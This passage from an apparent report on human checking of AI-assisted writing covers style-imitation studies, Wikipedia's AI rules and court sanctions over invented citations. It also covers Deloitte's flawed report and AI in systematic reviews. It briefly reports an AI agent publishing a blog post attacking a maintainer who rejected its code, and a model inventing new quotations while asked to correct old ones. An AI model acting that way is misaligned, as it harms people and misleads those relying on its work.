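| Share choosing the AI passage | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Expert writers, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Expert writers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
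| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |

The percentages for prompted models are calculated from the published odds ratios, which can make the preferences look larger than they were. For example, the odds ratio of 8.16 for the experts' view of style means that they chose the AI in 74% of comparisons, not that they preferred it eightfold. On quality, the experts modestly preferred the fine-tuned model, with a margin of error from about 52% to 63%.

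The reversal suggests that the experts had objected to how the prompted models wrote, and that training could change this. A description and 20 examples had failed to convey an author's style, but training on the author's complete works conveyed it without anyone stating rules for it.

Some of the improvement probably came from removing chatbot habits from the prose. Pangram recognised 97% of the prompted passages as AI text but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and after fine-tuning, clichés no longer helped explain which passages the experts disliked. How much an author had written made almost no difference to the result. But the models also learned something about each author, since training raised the typical preference for the AI's style by 34 percentage points and for its quality by only 13.

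The human writers were at some disadvantage because they had 20 excerpts and whatever they remembered of the author, while the fine-tuned model had trained on all of the author's books. They were also imitating somebody else, so the result doesn't show that readers prefer the AI's writing to Atwood's, or to these writers' own stories.

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them they had preferred AI passages. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and some began to doubt their own expertise. Some decided that the value of writing lies more in its process and intention than in the quality of the prose. The paper describes the same kind of experiment with a panel of the same size, so its similar results are not independent confirmation.

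### What short imitations cannot test

A 450-word passage doesn't require a writer to sustain a plot or an argument, and nobody checks fiction for truth. The task also supplied the content, so the model didn't have to decide what to say.

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* suggests that the quality of AI writing depends heavily on how much content the model is given. Models working from a 30-word summary had median scores between 4.8 and 6.6 out of 10. With 150 to 200 words of detail, the newest models of early 2025 reached about 7, while creative writing students given the same detail scored 8.6. The scores came from the trained scoring model, which is imperfect, but the improvement suggests that some of what reads as bad style is a lack of material, which in a research report has to come from the research.

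All the expert comparisons above used models from 2024, and there is less evidence from 2026. In March 2026, *The New York Times* ran a blind quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI passages, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues. The participants were newspaper readers who chose to take the quiz, not a panel of editors, so the result is more comparable to the findings for general readers than to those for experts.

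### Wikipedia's written signs

Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing, compiled by volunteers who remove AI text from the site, lists typical patterns of wording and formatting with real examples. It is advice, not policy, and it warns that human writing can show the same signs because models learned from human writing.

Wikipedia requires stronger evidence to delete a page. Its fast-track procedure, speedy deletion, covers pages that an AI wrote and no person reviewed. As of November 2025, only three signs of AI writing were enough to justify it: text addressed to the chatbot's user and two kinds of faulty citation. Other editors can check these without relying on anyone's judgment of the writing style.

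Wikipedia's rules on AI-generated content have become stricter. A guideline from November 2025 covered only new articles generated from scratch. In March 2026, editors extended it to existing articles after a discussion among more than 40 of them. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, describes the discussion as overwhelmingly in favour. One editor told 404 Media, in *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, that reports about AI text were overwhelming editors.

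Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) reprints the rule's two exceptions. Editors may use a model to translate articles from other languages, and to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. The guideline warns that a model can change a sentence so that its source no longer supports it. Human editors also change meaning. In the 2024 study, about 30% of the writers' replacements and insertions did so, by a rough automatic measure. Such changes do no harm in a short story, but an encyclopedia editor needs to check each one against the source.

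### False accusations and failed verification

Even people who are good at recognising AI text make mistakes. Wikipedia's AI Cleanup guide cites research in which heavy users of language models correctly identified AI text about 90% of the time, and it advises editors not to trust their impressions too much.

As with automated reference checkers, false alarms can outnumber correct ones when real cases are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 new articles are AI-written and an editor identifies both AI and human writing correctly 90% of the time. The editor will flag 45 of the AI articles and 95 of the human ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged articles will be human-written. If half the articles are AI-written, only one in ten flagged articles will be human-written. Editors who look only at articles that already seem suspicious are somewhere between these cases.

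Software has the same problem on a smaller scale. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) set detectors to flag 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5, which then flagged just over 5% of new English articles. If the detectors still flagged 1% of human-written articles, nearly one in five of the new articles they flagged was written by a human.

Correctly identifying an article as AI-written does not show whether it is accurate. Wiki Education, an organisation that trains students and other newcomers to edit Wikipedia, ran 3,078 of its participants' new articles through the AI detector Pangram, which flagged 178. Staff spent a month of summer 2025 checking those articles against their sources. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that only 7% of the 178 had fake sources, but more than two-thirds failed verification, Wikipedia's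 term for when a cited source does not support the claim. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed.

Checking only whether the sources existed would therefore have caught about 12 articles, but at least 119 failed verification. Most of the text that staff removed had seemed acceptable on first reading. The review covered only flagged articles, so it doesn't show how often newcomers' own writing fails the same check.

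Rewriting such an article in better prose would make matters worse. According to the guide to signs of AI writing, editors should not treat the signs as the problem to fix, because removing them can make the deeper faults harder to detect. The fine-tuning experiment shows how completely the signs can disappear.

Wiki Education now uses the detector only to decide which text needs checking. According to its *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), staff remove flagged text from live articles and ask the participant to quote the source passage that supports each claim. Anyone who can do so may restore the text, so a student wrongly flagged by the detector can clear the text without proving who wrote it.

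The share of student work that Pangram flags has fallen to just over 10% since Wiki Education began warning participants in mid-2025. The warnings probably helped, but the organisation has no good way to measure how much AI text the detector misses, and some students may have switched to tools that disguise it.

Wikipedia's editors tightened the rules for AI-assisted translators working for an organisation called OKA after errors appeared in their articles. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* reports that translators now face a block if they receive four justified warnings within six months for content that fails verification, even if the translation sounds natural.

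## Court filings, consultancy reports and news stories that passed review

Law firms, consultancies and news organisations check text before releasing it, yet all three have released fake AI-generated quotations. Court filings give the most detail about how this happens, because the opposing side looks for mistakes and judges can order lawyers to explain who checked what.

Lawyers cite earlier decisions in their written arguments, called briefs, to show the judge how courts have already ruled. Anyone with a legal database can check whether a cited case exists, but somebody has to read the case to know whether it supports the argument.

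### Sullivan & Cromwell's citation review

On 9 April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a New York firm with more than 900 lawyers, filed an emergency motion in a bankruptcy case linked to Prince Group. The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist (Legal Cheek, 2026). Nine days after the filing, Sullivan & Cromwell partner Andrew Dietderich wrote to the judge to apologise for the AI-generated errors (Wilbur, 2026).

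The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, reprints part of the letter, which includes a schedule correcting each error. Dietderich wrote that the people preparing the motion had not followed the firm's AI policies, and that a separate review of the citations had missed the errors. Insurance Journal (2026) notes that he did not identify the AI program in the letter.

The failure of the citation review is the more surprising of the two, because a reviewer can catch an invented case by looking it up, without knowing whether a person or a model wrote the brief. Either nobody looked this case up, or somebody did and the final draft wasn't corrected.

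### Removing the quotation marks and keeping the claim

*Leiske v. Kidd* is a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which handles corporate cases. A partner at the firm Richards, Layton & Finger filed a brief for the plaintiffs on 22 January 2026. Five days later, the defendants pointed out that the brief contained invented citations, quotations and statements of law. The partner admitted the next day to using AI to revise the text without verifying the citations, blamed an oversight in a paralegal's review, and filed a corrected brief.

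The correction removed the quotation marks around false statements of law but kept the statements. The Delaware Court of Chancery's July order in *Leiske v. Kidd* (2026) includes an example. The corrected brief still cited a 2002 decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, for the principle that people who manage a company on others' behalf almost always have a personal financial stake in line with the company's. *Perconti* is about spending corporate funds for personal benefit and doesn't contain that principle. The brief no longer presented the principle as a quotation, but still presented it as one that Delaware courts recognise. To correct the sentence, the partner would have had to read *Perconti*, then find a case that supported the point or drop the point.

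Instead, the partner insisted in a second letter that the cited authorities were real and supported the arguments, and complained that the defendants should have discussed the errors privately first. Judge Lori Will answered that there is "nothing to negotiate or compromise" when a lawyer submits false citations. She ordered the partner to state who had entered the prompts, which tools the checkers had used, whether the paralegal's edits had reached the final brief, and whether the partner had read the cited opinions before filing the correction. A record made during the check would have contained most of this information, but the court had to ask for it more than five months later.

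*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a law firm partner filed a brief without verifying the cases it cited. A junior lawyer and a paralegal were responsible for checking the citations, which the partner did not recheck after their review. The partner chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool the firm had not approved for general use.

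In November the court ordered the partner to pay $2,500. It did not penalize the firm, which required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees in AI ethics. This gives firms a good reason to write a policy and hold training, but less reason to check whether anyone follows it.

### Corrected briefs that were still false

Lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, made a similar mistake in a lawsuit against Nevada brothels. *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (Masnick, 2026) quotes the ruling at length. A local lawyer drafted a motion with AI, and the group's six lawyers on the case were supposed to check the citations. One defendant, Bistro, pointed out invented sources and quotations. The plaintiff's lawyers dismissed this as quibbling in a reply that contained further misquotations.

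About a month after Bistro pointed those out too, the lawyers filed an amended motion. It still cited a nonexistent case, *Cross*, and cited a real one, *Marcum*, for a point it does not address. Masnick's headline refers to "more fake cases" in the corrected brief, but the quoted passages describe only errors that the lawyers had failed to remove.

These two citations supported a central argument of the motion, which was that under Nevada law a contract made under threat is void from the start rather than just open to cancellation. One of the group's lawyers told the judge that the argument stood without them. But the plaintiff's new local lawyer admitted finding no Nevada law that supported it, so an honest correction would have removed the argument as well as the citations. The judge denied the motion and ordered the group and the first local lawyer's firm to pay Bistro's legal fees.

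In *Brooks v. Lowe's Home Centers*, a lawyer had Claude write a brief, and a law clerk found that it contained invented quotations. The lawyer told Claude to correct them, but Claude made up more, according to Reason's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff*. The judge later found misquoted and mischaracterised cases. Apparently nobody had checked the second draft as carefully as the first.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known early case, from 2023, lawyers cited court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. When the other side and the court challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the supposed opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court decisions, records that these copies contained further false citations.

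Legal research products that retrieve real documents can also hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found rates of 17% to 33%. Newer versions may do better, but the reviewer still needs to compare the final text with the court opinions.

### Five signatures and no check

A lawyer who signs a brief in an American federal court certifies under Rule 11 that its legal claims are sound, as far as the lawyer knows after a reasonable inquiry. Delaware's Court of Chancery has a similar rule, and Will wrote that lawyers cannot delegate this duty to a paralegal, let alone to an AI program. But a reader can't tell from the signature whether the lawyer checked the citations.

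*Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), a patent case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, shows that having several lawyers sign a brief can add little protection against errors. Five lawyers signed briefs that contained invented law. The court collected a sworn account from each of what they had done, and ip fray's *Patent lawyers slapped with $12,000 fine for AI-generated submissions* lists the fines.

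| Lawyer who signed | Work on the two briefs | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Co-counsel with a small practice | Wrote most of the text with ChatGPT and did not verify the citations | $5,000 |
| Lead lawyer | Never looked at them before filing | $3,000 |
| Colleague of the lead lawyer | Worked on the response to a different motion | $3,000 |
| Local lawyer in Kansas | Read them in full on the day they were due, without checking citations | $1,000 |
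| Another colleague of the lead lawyer | Drafted early versions of some sections | None |

The local lawyer said that none of the quotations or citations had stood out, and that the drafters seemed responsible for their accuracy. Nobody checked the AI's citations, so having more people sign did not correct any of the errors.

The judge listed 11 problems in one of the briefs. The brief cited a Kansas case, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, that does not exist. The case number given belongs to a Social Security appeal that the same judge had handled. The brief also included an invented quotation from another decision, *Liquid Dynamics*, saying that courts should not exclude an expert's evidence simply because the expert had misread the patent's claims. In the real decision, the appeal court approved excluding expert evidence for that reason. Deleting the quotation would have left the brief relying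 on a case that went against it.

Other lawyers checked their citations only in part. In *Pennantia v. Rose Cay Maritime*, lead counsel confirmed in the LexisNexis database that the cases were real and relevant, but did not compare the quotations with the opinions (explanation reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reminder*, 2025). In a case about layoffs at the US disaster agency FEMA, a lawyer sent an AI-drafted motion to an associate for fact-checking, read the cases only for general relevance, and missed the invented quotations (Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case*).

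Klemchuk's *Sanctions for Misuse of AI in Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes a lead lawyer at a firm of about 440 who said that the final review of a brief before filing did not include checking the cases. The lawyer who drafted the brief had previously published on the dangers of AI.

In another case, a new lawyer used AI for a brief, and a local lawyer signed and filed it at the request of a senior lawyer in New York. Neither the senior nor the local lawyer had read the cited cases. The senior lawyer then fired the new lawyer. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) found that both the senior and the local lawyer had violated their obligations, and criticised the senior lawyer for firing the new lawyer instead of treating the mistake as a lesson. The firing also did not address the other two lawyers' failure to read the cases.

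### Counting cases and proving that AI was involved

Charlotin's database listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026). The total grew by about half in under five months, though Charlotin also adds older cases as they come to light.

The database covers decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, usually fake citations but also other false arguments. Many entries involve people representing themselves, who may have had no reviewer. Charlotin leaves out allegations that a court did not endorse, though he includes a few cases of suspected but unconfirmed AI use as a judgement call.

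These cases don't show how often human review fails. When a colleague finds an invented case and deletes it before filing, no court writes a decision about it and no newspaper reports it. False citations that neither the judge nor the other side notices also go unrecorded. Nobody knows how many briefs lawyers have written with AI and checked properly.

An invented citation does not prove that AI was involved. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two nonexistent cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer admitted not checking the citations sufficiently and could not explain where the cases had come from, but stated that nobody had used generative AI to write that section of the brief. The court struck the citations and the arguments attached to them, and referred the lawyer for possible discipline. It did not decide where the citations had come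 from.

Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) points out that a tracker of AI incidents listed the case with "generative artificial intelligence" as the system involved, although the tracker's rules exclude judgments that do not establish the origin of a false citation. The entry's claim that AI was involved is therefore unsupported, and the entry even includes the lawyer's denial.

The denial doesn't prove that AI wasn't involved either. The lawyer could have unknowingly copied the citations from somebody else's AI-written text. Other courts have inferred AI use from the citations themselves. Guam Courts' *Decision and Order Imposing Sanctions* (2026) cites a New York court that rejected a "vehement" denial on such evidence. The inference is reasonable when a brief has dozens of invented cases with plausible names and numbers, but weaker when it has only two.

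The origin of a false citation hardly matters in deciding whether a lawyer failed to check it. In March 2026, in *Prososki v. Regan*, the Nebraska Supreme Court struck a divorce brief with many false citations and dismissed the appeal. According to Legal AI Governance, the court held that a lawyer's duties of honesty, competence and diligence are the same with or without AI. Legal AI Governance counts 57 defective citations in the brief and reports that the lawyer was suspended in April.

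### Proof of checking and the effect of sanctions

Some courts now require more than the usual signature. Since December 2024, every brief in Nebraska's federal court has needed a certificate stating either that nobody used generative AI to draft it or that a signer verified all the generated text, including the citations. The law firm Ropes & Gray, which tracks such rules, reports that one judge let a brief stand without the certificate because the brief did not misstate the law, and only warned the plaintiff about future filings. UNC Law Library mentions a 2026 change to court rules that requires filings to verify that the authorities in them "exist and are accurately cited".

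These certificates make it harder to claim ignorance, but they are still only statements that a check took place. A lawyer who wrongly believes that a colleague has read the cases can sign one in good faith. A better record would have a row for each citation, with a link to the opinion, the passage that supports the claim and the name of the person who read it. A checker filling in the row for *Perconti* would have found no passage to copy. Wiki Education already asks for the supporting passage before it lets flagged text back into Wikipedia.

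Courts have been more demanding after a failure. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Judge Issues Public Admonition, $12,000 Sanctions for Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the lawyer who used ChatGPT in the Kansas case had to file a description of new checking procedures, report the ruling to disciplinary authorities and give up permission to appear in that court. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Addresses AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026) recommends that lawyers promptly notify the court, file a completely correct version, take full responsibility and explain how the mistake happened before a judge orders them to.

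It is unknown whether sanctions reduce these errors. The number of cases is rising, but so is the use of AI. Brinsa cites a Stanford study of complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, filed by lawyers in Santa Clara County, California. It estimated that the AI-assisted share rose from about 5% in 2024 to about a third in 2026. If AI use grew that fast elsewhere, incidents could rise even if each lawyer became more careful.

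Some lawyers offend again after a penalty. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a defamation case, a judge sanctioned the defendants' lawyers over a brief with nearly thirty defective citations. Emails between the lawyers showed that the drafts they had exchanged contained the same errors as the filed version, according to the AI Incident Database. The judge later imposed another $5,000 in sanctions for further mis-citation in the same case (Reason's *$5K Sanctions for Repeated Mis-Citation in Coomer v. Lindell*). This one case does not indicate how many other lawyers the first sanction deterred.

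The penalties are also unpredictable. The local lawyer in Kansas paid $1,000, but in November a Delaware federal judge sanctioned two lawyers and spared a local lawyer who had received the filing at the last minute (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). Clients may lose nothing or a great deal. The plaintiffs in *Leiske* won their fee dispute despite the false brief, but the husband in *Prososki* lost his appeal. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits, though their credibility is "in tatters" (AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026)).

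### A consultancy report and a news story

Consultancies and news organisations have no opposing counsel to check their citations, so errors often come to light only if a reader happens to know the sources. In July 2025 the Australian government published a Deloitte report, which had cost about A$440,000, on the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a nonexistent book attributed to a law professor at the same university. The report also contained other invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte was responsible for checking the text before delivery, and the department had accepted it.

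In October the department published a corrected version with a disclosure that Deloitte had used GPT-4o, and Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department stressed that the recommendations had not changed. Rudge objected that the new version often replaced one invented reference with several real ones, which suggested that the original claims were not based on any particular source. A writer who adds references to a finished claim tends to look for sources that agree with it, so the corrected list is weak evidence that the claim is true, though the recommendations may have had a sound basis in other parts of the review.

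In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published a story about AI misbehaviour that contained invented quotations from Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python plotting library matplotlib. Shambaugh had rejected code from an AI agent, and the agent had responded with a blog post attacking him. Shambaugh pointed out that he had never said or written the sentences the story attributed to him. The reporter explained that he had been working while ill and had used AI tools to help extract quotations from Shambaugh's blog, but had ended up with a model's paraphrases.

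Ars Technica already prohibited AI-generated material unless it was labelled. Its editor apologised and withdrew the whole article, which corrected the error more fully than deleting the quotation marks would have. An editor could have found the false quotations before publication by searching Shambaugh's public post for each one.

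## Systematic reviews that divide the work by rule

Teams that write systematic reviews decide who will check what before they start. A systematic review answers a question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, by finding and combining all the studies that have tested it. Doctors' guidelines rely heavily on these reviews. Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner (2026), in *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI*, describe the usual stages:

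1. The team writes a protocol, which sets out the question and the criteria a study must meet.
2. It searches databases for every study that might qualify.
3. It screens the results, often tens of thousands, by reading titles and abstracts and then the full text of the promising papers.
4. It extracts data from each study that qualifies, such as the number of patients and the outcomes.
5. It judges each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that weak methods distorted the result.
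6. It combines the results statistically and writes the conclusions.

In medicine this typically takes 10 to 14 months, according to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool*.

Traditionally, two people separately screen the same abstracts and extract the same data, then compare their answers. One may catch a relevant abstract that the other overlooked after hours of reading. Disagreements also show where the criteria are unclear. This double work has given researchers good estimates of how often people get the task wrong, which lawyers and journalists lack for their own work.

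A person who screens abstracts alone wrongly excludes about 13% of the relevant studies, according to a trial cited in *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025). Tahmasebi and colleagues put the error rate for extraction at around 15% of items, with most errors being minor slips such as rounding. *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews* (Gartlehner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues, 2025) reports that the extraction error rate can reach 50%, depending on the topic and the reviewer's experience.

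### Extraction by AI with a human checker

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared data extraction done entirely by people with extraction done by Claude and checked by a person, during six real reviews. The comparison covered 9,341 items from 63 studies. Adjudicators judged the answers without knowing which method had produced them.

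| | Claude and a human checker | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| Items correct | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Items with a major error | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Share of the available data found | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Share of the extracted data that was right | 99.2% | 98.9% |

Using Claude saved a median of 41 minutes per study, although the researchers found it hard to track time consistently. The evidence that it was at least as accurate is stronger than the evidence that it was more accurate. The published margin of error for accuracy, about 0.6 points either way, comes from treating all 9,341 items as independent. A confusing paper can cause many errors at once, so the real uncertainty is larger. The difference in major errors could easily be due to chance.

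Most errors with both methods were omissions, which are hard for a checker to notice. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) found that models working alone also left out a lot, though what they extracted was usually right. Task-specific prompts improved the share of data the models found by up to 15%.

The Claude versions in this study date from 2023 and 2024, but newer models still need checking. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, the model took 27 seconds per study. With human review, extraction took just under 14 minutes, 22 minutes less than people took alone.

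A randomised trial published in 2026, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, found that AI saved about 23% of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant. Accuracy was 100% with and without AI, but the experts judged only nine items with AI and 11 without. With no errors in nine items, the true error rate with AI could still be as high as about 28%.

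### Rerunning twelve Cochrane reviews

Cochrane, an international network of researchers, publishes some of the most rigorous systematic reviews. In June 2025 Christian Cao, a medical student at the University of Toronto, and colleagues announced that their system, otto-SR, had reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews in two days. *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes the system, in which GPT-4.1 screens the papers and another OpenAI model, o3-mini-high, extracts the data.

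*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* first compares otto-SR with graduate-level researchers on 32,357 records from five earlier reviews, using the original reviewers' final decisions as the correct answers. Sensitivity, the share of relevant studies kept, was 96.7% for otto-SR and 81.7% for the researchers. Specificity, the share of irrelevant records discarded, was about 98% for both. In data extraction, otto-SR was right on 93.1% of items and the researchers on 79.7%. The correct answers for extraction came from adjudicators who re-examined the original reviewers' data under blinded conditions.

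Across the 12 Cochrane reviews, otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, while the original authors had found 64. With the new data, the result became statistically significant in two reviews and was no longer significant in one.

Two people reviewed every discrepancy between otto-SR and the original reviews. They also verified the screening and extraction behind the new results, so the changed findings came from the AI and human checkers together. The first summary said the system worked "autonomously" and with "superhuman performance", but the revised one drops both claims. As with the specialists' disputes with an AI checker, reviewing discrepancies could not reveal a relevant study that both otto-SR and the original reviews had excluded.

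In *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews* (Price, 2025), Justin Clark of Bond University objected that otto-SR "only does two of the big tasks of a review". The revised otto-SR paper adds a third task, judging risk of bias. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, otto-SR scored 0.98 for randomised trials but only 0.74 for studies of diagnostic tests. The user still has to supply the search results.

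Outsiders cannot easily repeat the study because the team has not released otto-SR to the public (UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*). More broadly, *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (2026) found that studies of these tools seldom reported safeguards that a reader could verify.

### Screening 5,000 abstracts

Suppose a search returns 5,000 abstracts, of which 100 are relevant. A person working alone keeps 87% of the relevant ones, in line with the 13% miss rate above, and an AI system keeps 97%, about the same as otto-SR. Both discard 98% of the irrelevant ones. When two screeners work in parallel, any abstract that either of them keeps goes on to full-text reading. If their mistakes are independent, the average results are:

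| Who screens the abstracts | Relevant studies lost | Abstracts people read, counting repeats | Full papers to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 1.7 | 10,000 | 292 |
| One person and AI | 0.4 | 5,000 | 294 |
| AI alone | 3 | 0 | 195 |
| One person alone | 13 | 5,000 | 185 |
| AI first, then one person reads only what it kept | 15.6 | 195 | 86 |

Two people who each miss 13% of the relevant studies will both miss 13% of 13%, or about 1.7 studies out of 100. If an AI that misses 3% replaces one of them, the loss falls to 3% of 13%, or about 0.4 studies out of 100, and people read half as many abstracts. If the AI replaces both, people read no abstracts, but three studies out of 100 are lost.

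The arrangement in the last row loses the most studies, even though a person checks the AI's work. The person sees only the studies the AI kept, so any relevant studies they wrongly reject are lost in addition to those the AI wrongly discarded.

In practice, screeners tend to miss the same difficult abstracts. If their misses overlapped completely, two people would miss 13 studies, while a person and the AI would miss three. The human process in the otto-SR test lost about 18 of every 100 relevant studies, far more than expected if screeners' misses were independent, though some may have been lost at the full-text stage.

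AI accuracy also varies. One evidence review, reported in Gartlehner and colleagues' statement on rapid reviews, found that AI tools made wrong screening decisions 0% to 29% of the time, with a median of 10%. If the AI in the example kept only 80% of the relevant studies, it would lose 20 working alone but only 2.6 when paired with a person. A team that doesn't know how well a tool works on its topic therefore takes a much smaller risk by replacing one screener than by replacing both.

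### What the joint guidance permits

The position statement by Flemyng and colleagues applies to Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Authors may use AI in a review if they can demonstrate that it will not compromise the review's rigour and if people oversee it. The authors remain responsible for the content, methods and findings, including the decision to use AI.

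Authors must declare any AI that makes or suggests judgements, such as whether a study qualifies or how biased it is. They generally don't need to declare AI help with spelling or grammar. The declaration should give the tool's name, version and date of use, its purpose, the evidence that it works, its limitations and any financial interest the authors have in it.

Under the statement, authors should justify the tool for their own review and plan its use in the protocol. They can rely on published evaluations, preferably independent ones on similar material, or on a similar review that has already justified the same tool. If they are still unsure, they may need to run a pilot. The statement sets no pass mark for tools. Farhad Shokraneh, who researches systematic reviews, complained to The New Republic that the guidance "tells people what to do, without telling them how to do it". Cochrane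 (2026) reports that a March update to the underlying recommendations, known as RAISE, clarified the framework for assessing tools.

A pilot can use up much of the time that AI would save. Under the rule for clean checks described earlier, reviewers must test an AI on about 60 relevant abstracts and find no misses to show that it keeps more than 95% of relevant studies. In the example, only 2% of abstracts are relevant, so people would have to screen about 3,000 of the 5,000 to find 60. Evidence from similar reviews is therefore very valuable.

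Cochrane's rules are stricter for rapid reviews, which take shortcuts to finish sooner. Authors may not fully automate any step, but the guidance encourages them to use AI as a second check where only one person screens studies or extracts data, with a person verifying the output and making the final decision. The rules therefore allow the arrangement in the second row of the screening table but not the one in the third.

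### Cochrane's own trial

Tahmasebi and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of 253 people who produce reviews and guidelines, 89% of whom had used an automation tool. Users often abandoned the tools, mainly because they did not know how well the tools worked.

Cochrane has therefore started a trial called CESAR, which is testing two commercial tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, in 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. It compares human, partly automated and fully automated screening and extraction. The organisers can drop a tool that does badly and add a new one without restarting the trial. In September 2026, Cochrane expected findings later that year.

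The trial's standards come partly from a survey of what users expect of AI. Gartlehner's *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* (CESAR) drops a tool from extraction if it finds less than 90% of the data. In the 2025 study of Claude, Claude with a checker found 89.4% and people alone found 86.5%. Both methods would have failed if CESAR measures this the same way, so users apparently expect more of AI than people achieve.

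Financial interests complicate such evaluations. RTI International, one of Gartlehner's employers, invested in Nested Knowledge in 2024. Gartlehner discloses the investment and reports having no personal stake. A Cochrane journal retracted a paper by Nested Knowledge's founder and colleagues over conflicts of interest, even though they had declared their shares in the company (Retraction Watch's *‘Disappointed’: Cochrane journal asked researchers to publish article, then retracted it*).

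### Why people keep each stage

| Stage | Role of people | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Question and protocol | Decide | Judgement about what patients and doctors need to know |
| Search | Choose databases and search terms | Evidence: AI tools lack access to some databases |
| Screening | Screen alongside AI | Evidence: accuracy varies by tool and topic |
| Extraction | Check the AI's data | Evidence: omissions |
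| Risk of bias | Decide, sometimes with AI suggestions | Evidence and judgement |
| Synthesis and conclusions | Interpret the results | Judgement about what they mean for care |
| Publication | Answer for the whole review | Accountability |

Better tools and more testing could remove the reasons for human review that are based on evidence. Authors will remain accountable, but that does not require them to repeat each step. They already answer for results from statistical software without redoing the arithmetic, because others have tested the software. The rapid review group calls human oversight a "methodological imperative", which implies that no test result would be enough to end it. The group also accepts that human overseers make mistakes, so trials like CESAR should test whether oversight improves a given step.

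The best argument for more automation is that the present process is error-prone and slow. People working alone got 11% of items wrong in the 2025 extraction study, and the otto-SR rerun changed the statistical significance of results in three of 12 reviews. Delay also does harm, since reviews can be out of date when they appear, as even accelerated ones often were early in the Covid-19 pandemic. AI could also help teams include studies in languages they cannot read.

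Cochrane's editor-in-chief argues in Nature's *Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews* that current tools are far from ready. In Cochrane's experience, each review has so far taken longer with AI than without it, because both the tool and its users need long training. Most tools come from private companies that do not reveal how they work, so nobody can inspect them for a bias towards trials with good results for a particular drug company. Teams could test for such a bias by comparing the studies a tool wrongly excludes, but they would need many known errors to see a pattern. Some tools select different studies when a user repeats the same question, which makes a review hard to reproduce.

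The editor-in-chief would rather use AI to build shared databases than to write individual reviews. A team reviewing malaria treatments for children and a team reviewing treatments for adults now screen studies and extract data separately. If AI built one database of malaria studies and people verified it, both teams could skip that work. Many reviews could then rely on the same checks, but any error the checkers missed would spread to those reviews too.

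## How people divide research and writing tasks with AI at work

Most people who use AI at work decide task by task how much to hand over, without a protocol like the one for a systematic review or rules like those Schwartz set himself for supervising Claude. Evidence of how they divide the work comes from surveys, which rely on people's own descriptions, and from AI companies' usage records, which show part of what people do. In *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (2025), an AI system interviewed 1,250 professionals, and 65% described AI's main role as helping with their work, while 35% said it did the work for them. Anthropic's records of Claude use at about that time classed 47% of use as collaborative and 49% as automated. The two groups of people were different, but the gap is a reason to treat people's descriptions of their own habits with caution.

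### How usage records class a conversation

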